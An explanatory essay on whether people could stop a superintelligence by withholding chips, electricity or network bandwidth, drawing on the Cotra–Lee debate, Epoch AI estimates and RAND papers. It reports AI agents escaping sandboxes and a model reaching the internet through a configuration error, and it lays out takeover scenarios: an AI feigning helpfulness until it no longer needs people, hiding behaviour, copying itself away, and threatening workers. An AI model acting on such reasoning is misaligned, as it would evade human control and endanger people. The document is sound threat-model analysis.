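Chipmaking depends on lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon discs called wafers. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. According to The Decoder's *The company with a monopoly on AI's most critical machine is racing* (2026), the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines and planned to build at least 60 of its standard model in 2026. It shipped 48 EUV machines of all kinds in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*.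 In the third quarter of 2026 it sold 17 for €4.1 billion, or about €240 million each, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). The same article reports that ASML expects demand to exceed what it can produce in 2027 and 2028, and that some customers already want to order for 2030.

A fabrication plant then builds the chip layer by layer, which takes months. Taiwan's TSMC had a record 72.5% of the world's contract chipmaking in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). The Tribune's *TSMC's global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) puts Samsung second with 5.9% and reports that TSMC's most advanced production lines were full. These market shares include chips for phones and many other products, so they don't show TSMC's share of AI chips. *TSMC's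 chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) reports that people in the industry think TSMC has become more open about using its bargaining power.

AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of it. Memory makers too depend on ASML's machines, and they accounted for 46% of its equipment revenue in the third quarter.

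Other factories join the processors to the memory and build them into servers, which go into data centres. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent theirs from companies like these, according to Epoch AI (2026).

Governments have already withheld part of this chain. From 2019 the Dutch government kept ASML from selling its most advanced (EUV) chipmaking machines to China. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, still made fairly advanced chips with older machines, though at greater expense, and its share of contract chipmaking reached 5.4% in the second quarter of 2026.

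A superintelligence might instead try to seize a fab, but it would still have to run it. *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* is a debate on this point between Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI. Lee imagines that everyone in the chip industry vanishes, leaving the machines and the textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things about particular machines that nobody has written down.

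Cotra replies that chipmakers could profit from training AI to do these workers' jobs, and that a capable enough AI could also read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error. In Lee's thought experiment, ordinary people learn the trade, and a superintelligence would presumably learn faster. But a wafer takes months to go through a fab, so even a superintelligence would need time for trial and error.

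### Living on the chips it already has

Running an AI system doesn't use up its chips the way baking uses up flour. If the chip factories closed, the system could keep running on the chips already in data centres until they wore out.

Epoch AI counts different kinds of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a common AI chip) that could do as many calculations per second. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. These figures are rough because, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains, chip companies rarely disclose exact sales and people disagree about how long the chips last. Elsewhere, Epoch AI gives a likely lifespan of three to six years.

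Suppose ASML, TSMC and the memory makers all stopped on the same day, and a fifth of the remaining chips failed each year. Of the 16 million running at the end of 2025, this would leave

after 3 years: 16 million × 0.8³ ≈ 8.2 million

after 10 years: 16 million × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 1.7 million

A system that controlled the world's existing chips could go without new ones for ten years and still have as much computing power as OpenAI had at the end of 2025, which was about 1.7 million H100-equivalents for all its research, training and customers. It might have more, because companies often replace working chips with newer ones that do more with the same electricity, and a system that couldn't get newer chips would have a reason to keep the old ones running.

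If the chip factories closed, a superintelligence would therefore stop growing long before it stopped running, because it could keep using the chips already made. That stock is also growing. The world's AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI expects similar growth in 2026.

To stop a system that already existed, people would have to reach the chips it was running on. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) argues that once somebody has trained a dangerous system, rules about training matter less and governments need some way to control where it runs.

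### Cutting the power

Control over electricity gives people much quicker leverage. A chip stops as soon as it loses power, though data centres usually have batteries and generators that can keep them running for hours or days.

OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, three times as much as a year earlier, and it expected to have more than 10 gigawatts in 2027. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that all the AI chips it tracks would draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice New York City's average use. Cooling and other equipment bring the total to about 20 gigawatts. That is less than 1% of the electricity the world generates, but much of it goes to a few very large sites.

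One of the largest is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, where Elon Musk's company xAI plans to expand to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. If its chips needed as much power as OpenAI's did, that would take

1.9 gigawatts × 1.4 / 1.7 ≈ 1.6 gigawatts

The site would use about as much power as one of the largest nuclear reactors produces, though newer chips would probably need less. Nobody could hide a site like this, and a grid operator could cut off its power.

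The grid also limits growth. In many places a large new connection takes years, which is one reason xAI installed its own gas turbines in Memphis. A site with turbines depends less on the grid operator but more on whoever runs the gas pipeline.

Solar panels would remove the need for fuel. In a sunny place, a site that used 1 gigawatt day and night would need many batteries and roughly 5 gigawatts of panels, which would cover about 100 square kilometres, the area of Paris. The panels would last for decades. A superintelligence with enough robots to install and repair them could replace the electricity humans supply far more easily than it could replace TSMC.

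### What it would take to do without people

The chips, power grid and networks that an AI runs on still need people to maintain them. If everyone died suddenly, the grid would probably fail within days, or a couple of weeks at most. AI Impacts concludes that an AI that killed everyone in a society like today's would probably doom itself.

In a post from early 2026, Cotra defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with their chips, power stations, factories and robots, that could go on making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. To keep running without humans, the AIs would have to repair the power supply and the buildings. To keep growing, they would also have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and then chips, and build new data centres and power stations. Eventually they would run short of some materials and have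 to invent substitutes.

Cotra thinks this is more likely than not to happen within ten years, and possible within five. Lee puts the chance of it happening within twenty years at less than 10%. His median guess is fifty years, and he gives a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

Cotra and Lee disagree mostly about robots. Companies already make thousands of humanoid robots, perhaps tens of thousands, but the robots aren't very useful. Cotra thinks their main problem is poor brains, which better AI would fix. Lee thinks their bodies are also far behind, especially their hands, and that they break down too often. He gives the example of a company whose delivery robots worked well and seemed ready to spread everywhere six years earlier. The company has grown since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere.

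Even with the same growth in production, the number of working robots can differ a hundredfold depending on how soon they break down. Suppose companies make 10,000 humanoid robots this year and double their output every year. By the end of the eleventh year they will have made about 20 million. If the robots last for decades, nearly all of them will be working. If each lasts a year, only the 10 million made in the final year will be working. If each lasts a week, which is Lee's example of a robot not worth buying, only about 200,000 will be working at any time.

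*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* suggests a much shorter time, about a year, for robots that build more robots. It identifies chip fabs as the main difficulty and suggests that the robots' industry would have to grow to about the size of the world economy. An industry that started at a millionth of that size would have to double every 18 days to get there in a year. Bacteria grow faster than that, but no industry has grown nearly that fast. Cotra also allows for a route without humanoid robots, in which a superintelligence designs tiny machines that copy themselves as bacteria do. Nobody knows whether a superintelligence could do this, which makes any forecast based on robot factories less reliable.

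An AI could also become less dependent on people without becoming self-sufficient. Cotra guesses that the current AI population needs tens of millions of people. She would like someone to track that number, because an AI that needed only a few thousand workers might be able to bribe or threaten them. The workers wouldn't have to be experts, since they could wear cameras and earpieces and follow the AI's instructions.

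Lee doubts that a few thousand people would be enough. If a fab needs copper from a mine in Chile, and a machine at the mine has a fault that robots can't fix, a person has to be there to fix it. Small jobs like this are spread across the world, so he thinks the number of people needed would stay in the tens of millions long after AI could run everything else.

An AI's need for human workers would protect fewer people than it seems to. Forty million workers would be only half of one per cent of humanity. They would need food, doctors and teachers for their children, and the people who provided these would need others in turn, so the AI might have to keep much of the economy going. But it wouldn't obviously have to keep all of it going, and people outside the part it kept couldn't put pressure on it by refusing to work.

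For humans to have control, the workers would also have to be able to refuse to work. Cotra thinks AIs could plausibly control the world while people still did the important physical work. People under occupation have often kept the railways running for an army they hated because the army could punish anyone who refused.

### Three kinds of bandwidth

Bandwidth is the rate at which data can move. An AI system moves data between a processor and its memory, between chips in a data centre, and between sites over a network.

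A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that developers set in training, takes up 2 terabytes if it uses two bytes for each. The time needed to move that much data depends heavily on where it is going:

| Connection | Typical rate | Time to move 2 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| An H100 and its own memory | 3.35 terabytes a second | 0.6 seconds |
| Chips in the same server | 0.45 terabytes a second each way | 4.4 seconds |
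| A fast data-centre network link | 400 gigabits a second | 40 seconds |
| A good home or office connection | 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours |

Network speeds are measured in bits per second, and a byte is eight bits, so the last figure is 16 trillion bits divided by a billion bits per second, or 16,000 seconds.

Memory matters most when a model is running. The model writes its answer a word or part of a word at a time, and for each one the chips must read many of the model's parameters. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* therefore uses memory bandwidth, rather than how many calculations the chips can do, to estimate how many AI researchers a company could run at once. But the memory is part of the chip package, so people can only stop making more of it, not withhold it from chips they have already delivered.

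People can cut the links between sites at any time. This would most hinder a system trying to train a successor on chips at several sites. In ordinary training, each group of chips processes different examples, and the groups exchange updates after every step to keep their copies of the model the same.

If two sites take 10 seconds over each step and then exchange 2 terabytes of updates, they wait 40 seconds for the exchange over a 400-gigabit-per-second link. That is wasteful but possible, and several links in parallel would shorten the wait. Over a 1-gigabit-per-second link, they wait 4.4 hours after each step, so a thousand steps would take six months.

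The sites can avoid much of this waiting by exchanging updates less often. Researchers have trained smaller models by letting separate groups of chips run for hundreds of steps before combining their updates. With 500 steps between exchanges, the two sites would compute for 5,000 seconds and then wait 16,000 seconds for each exchange, so they would be computing about a quarter of the time. If they also compressed the updates to a quarter of the size, each exchange would take 4,000 seconds. They could then send one round of updates while computing the next, and wouldn't have to wait.

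The two copies become different when they work separately, so the combined model may be worse. Even so, these methods could make a slow connection good enough for work that once needed one a hundred times as fast.

A finished system needs the network even less. Network bandwidth is the easiest kind for people to cut off, but a running system depends on it least. Its answers are mostly text, which uses little bandwidth, and it could send a complete copy of itself to another site in 4.4 hours over an office connection. Disconnecting its site completely would prevent this only if the system hadn't already copied itself elsewhere.

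### Who would have to refuse

Chips are owned by individual companies and governments, not by humans as a group, and these owners compete with one another and make money by running AI. ASML made a profit of almost €5 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Renting an AI chip for an hour cost about 30% more in May than at the start of that year, so anyone who refused to rent out chips was giving up more money than before.

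Companies even sell computing power to their rivals. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year for the whole of its Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2, although the two companies make competing models. A superintelligence might be able to rent chips too, perhaps through a company whose owner didn't know or didn't ask who the customer was.

Suppose ten firms each have a tenth of the world's AI chips, and a system needs a tenth. All ten have to refuse it. If each firm would refuse with probability 0.9, whatever the others did, the chance that all of them would is

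0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

A single owner of all the chips would refuse with probability 0.9. A resource is therefore easier to withhold when it has few owners, as long as they are willing. ASML is the only seller of EUV machines, so it could stop sales of new ones by refusing to sell, but this might not affect the system for years.

Governments could order companies to refuse it chips, electricity and bandwidth, and a few large owners are easier to instruct than many small ones. But governments would have to act together. If only one of the United States and China switched off its data centres, the system might still have somewhere to run, and the country that stopped might fear falling behind the other.

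### An eleven-day pause

OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models in September 2026 after one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company set teams of AI agents to look for ways out of their restricted environments, fixed the weaknesses they found and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

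A leading developer could still stop training its best models, and chose to do so at some expense. This is evidence that competition has not already made stopping impossible. OpenAI could also stop without anyone else's permission, even though it rents most of its chips.

But the pause was short, and OpenAI planned to start again once it had better safeguards. A company can give up 11 days of training much more easily than its business. The pause covered training and the company's internal use of its frontier models, so it doesn't show that OpenAI would cut off a system that millions of customers relied on. Even if OpenAI did, its competitors could keep running their own systems.

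The pause is also weak evidence about whether people could stop a superintelligence, because nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the models tried to prevent it. A superintelligence that expected to be paused might hide the behaviour that would prompt the pause, or copy itself elsewhere first.

In tests, OpenAI's agents used previously unknown software flaws and configuration errors to escape their restricted environments, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI says it found no way out that agents could easily have used while evading its monitoring. But in a separate review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the flaws affecting its products' safeguards, though the reviewers hadn't checked the fixes.

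### If it were already everywhere

Switching off one company's computers won't stop a system that is also running on other people's. Vox points out that models like Claude and ChatGPT already run in many data centres, and that a rogue AI would try to copy itself to as many servers as it could reach. Stopping it might mean shutting down large parts of the internet.

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, considers three measures that one country could in principle take quickly and alone. It could set off nuclear explosions high above the Earth, whose electromagnetic pulse damages electronics over a wide area. It could try to shut down the internet worldwide. Or it could release a specialised AI to hunt down the rogue one.

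None of these ways to stop a rogue AI is reliable, according to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), a summary of the paper. Other countries might mistake the nuclear explosions for an attack and retaliate. The internet has no central switch, because many separate organisations run it, and shutting it down would devastate the economy. An AI capable of hunting down and beating the rogue one might also be hard to control, leaving people with a rival system again.

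The electromagnetic pulse and the internet shutdown would also harm people, who depend on electricity and networks as the system does. Shops couldn't take card payments, water pumps would stop, and hospitals would have only their generators for power. A data centre with its own turbines or solar panels might outlast the city next to it. The system would know that a threat to cut off both sides is credible only if people could hold out longer than it could.

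Closing data centres would hurt people less than closing the internet. Five companies hold 71% of AI computing power, so a government could shut down most of it by contacting them, if they cooperated and the equipment was in countries that agreed. But the other 29% of the 16 million H100-equivalents is about 4.6 million, nearly three times what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Governments would need to know where those chips were, and it would help to list their locations in advance.

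Governments might also disagree about what was happening. In a RAND exercise, participants played senior American officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. According to RAND's *Infinite Potential*, the participants needed to establish who was behind the attack before they could shape an international response. If governments suspected each other, each might be unwilling to switch off its own AI.

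### When a shortage protects people

People who control a scarce resource can bargain with it, but they may also be using it themselves. A family that heats its home with electricity competes for it with data centres on the same grid. The formal argument for resource acquisition suggests that a system indifferent to people would take that electricity whenever it gained more than it lost by doing so.

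Suppose a superintelligence would gain 40 by taking the electricity, land and chips that people use for themselves. It would also lose whatever it gets from people's work, because they would be dead or would refuse to help it. The loss depends on how much it can do without them:

| What robots can do | Loss from breaking with people | Gain from taking what they use |
|---|---|---|
| Very little | 100 | 40 |
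| Run the power stations | 60 | 40 |
| Run the power stations and the fabs | 20 | 40 |

The system would cooperate in the first two cases and take the resources in the third, even though its goals and its opinion of people are the same in all three.

When the system is short of something people consume, they are in more danger, unless they also produce it, in which case they are safer. Suppose electricity becomes scarcer, so that the system would gain 70 by taking people's share. It would then turn on them as soon as robots could run the power stations, without waiting for robots that could run the fabs. A shortage of chips could have the opposite effect. If only people could make new ones, the loss from breaking with them might rise from 60 to 90, and the system would go on cooperating.

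A resource that gives people leverage over a superintelligence can stop doing so. Electricity gives them leverage while they run the power stations, but once robots run the stations, people are only customers who want some of the output.

People could try to slow this change by keeping jobs such as operating the main switches at power stations or repairing the machines in a fab. But Cotra expects chipmakers and AI companies to race to automate those jobs as soon as the technology works, because they could then produce more at lower cost. A company that kept its human workers for everyone's safety would pay the full cost and get only a small part of the benefit.

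A patient superintelligence could be helpful for years, design better robots, and wait until it would lose less than it gained by turning against people. People could demand promises from it while it still needed them, but they would face a commitment problem, because it might have no reason to keep those promises once it could do without them.

It also would not be obvious when people had lost their leverage. Cotra expects a period in which robots do most of the work, people still do odd jobs throughout the industry, and nobody is sure whether the AIs could manage without them. People could test this by refusing to work, but if they overestimated how much the AIs needed them, they might provoke a conflict they could no longer win.
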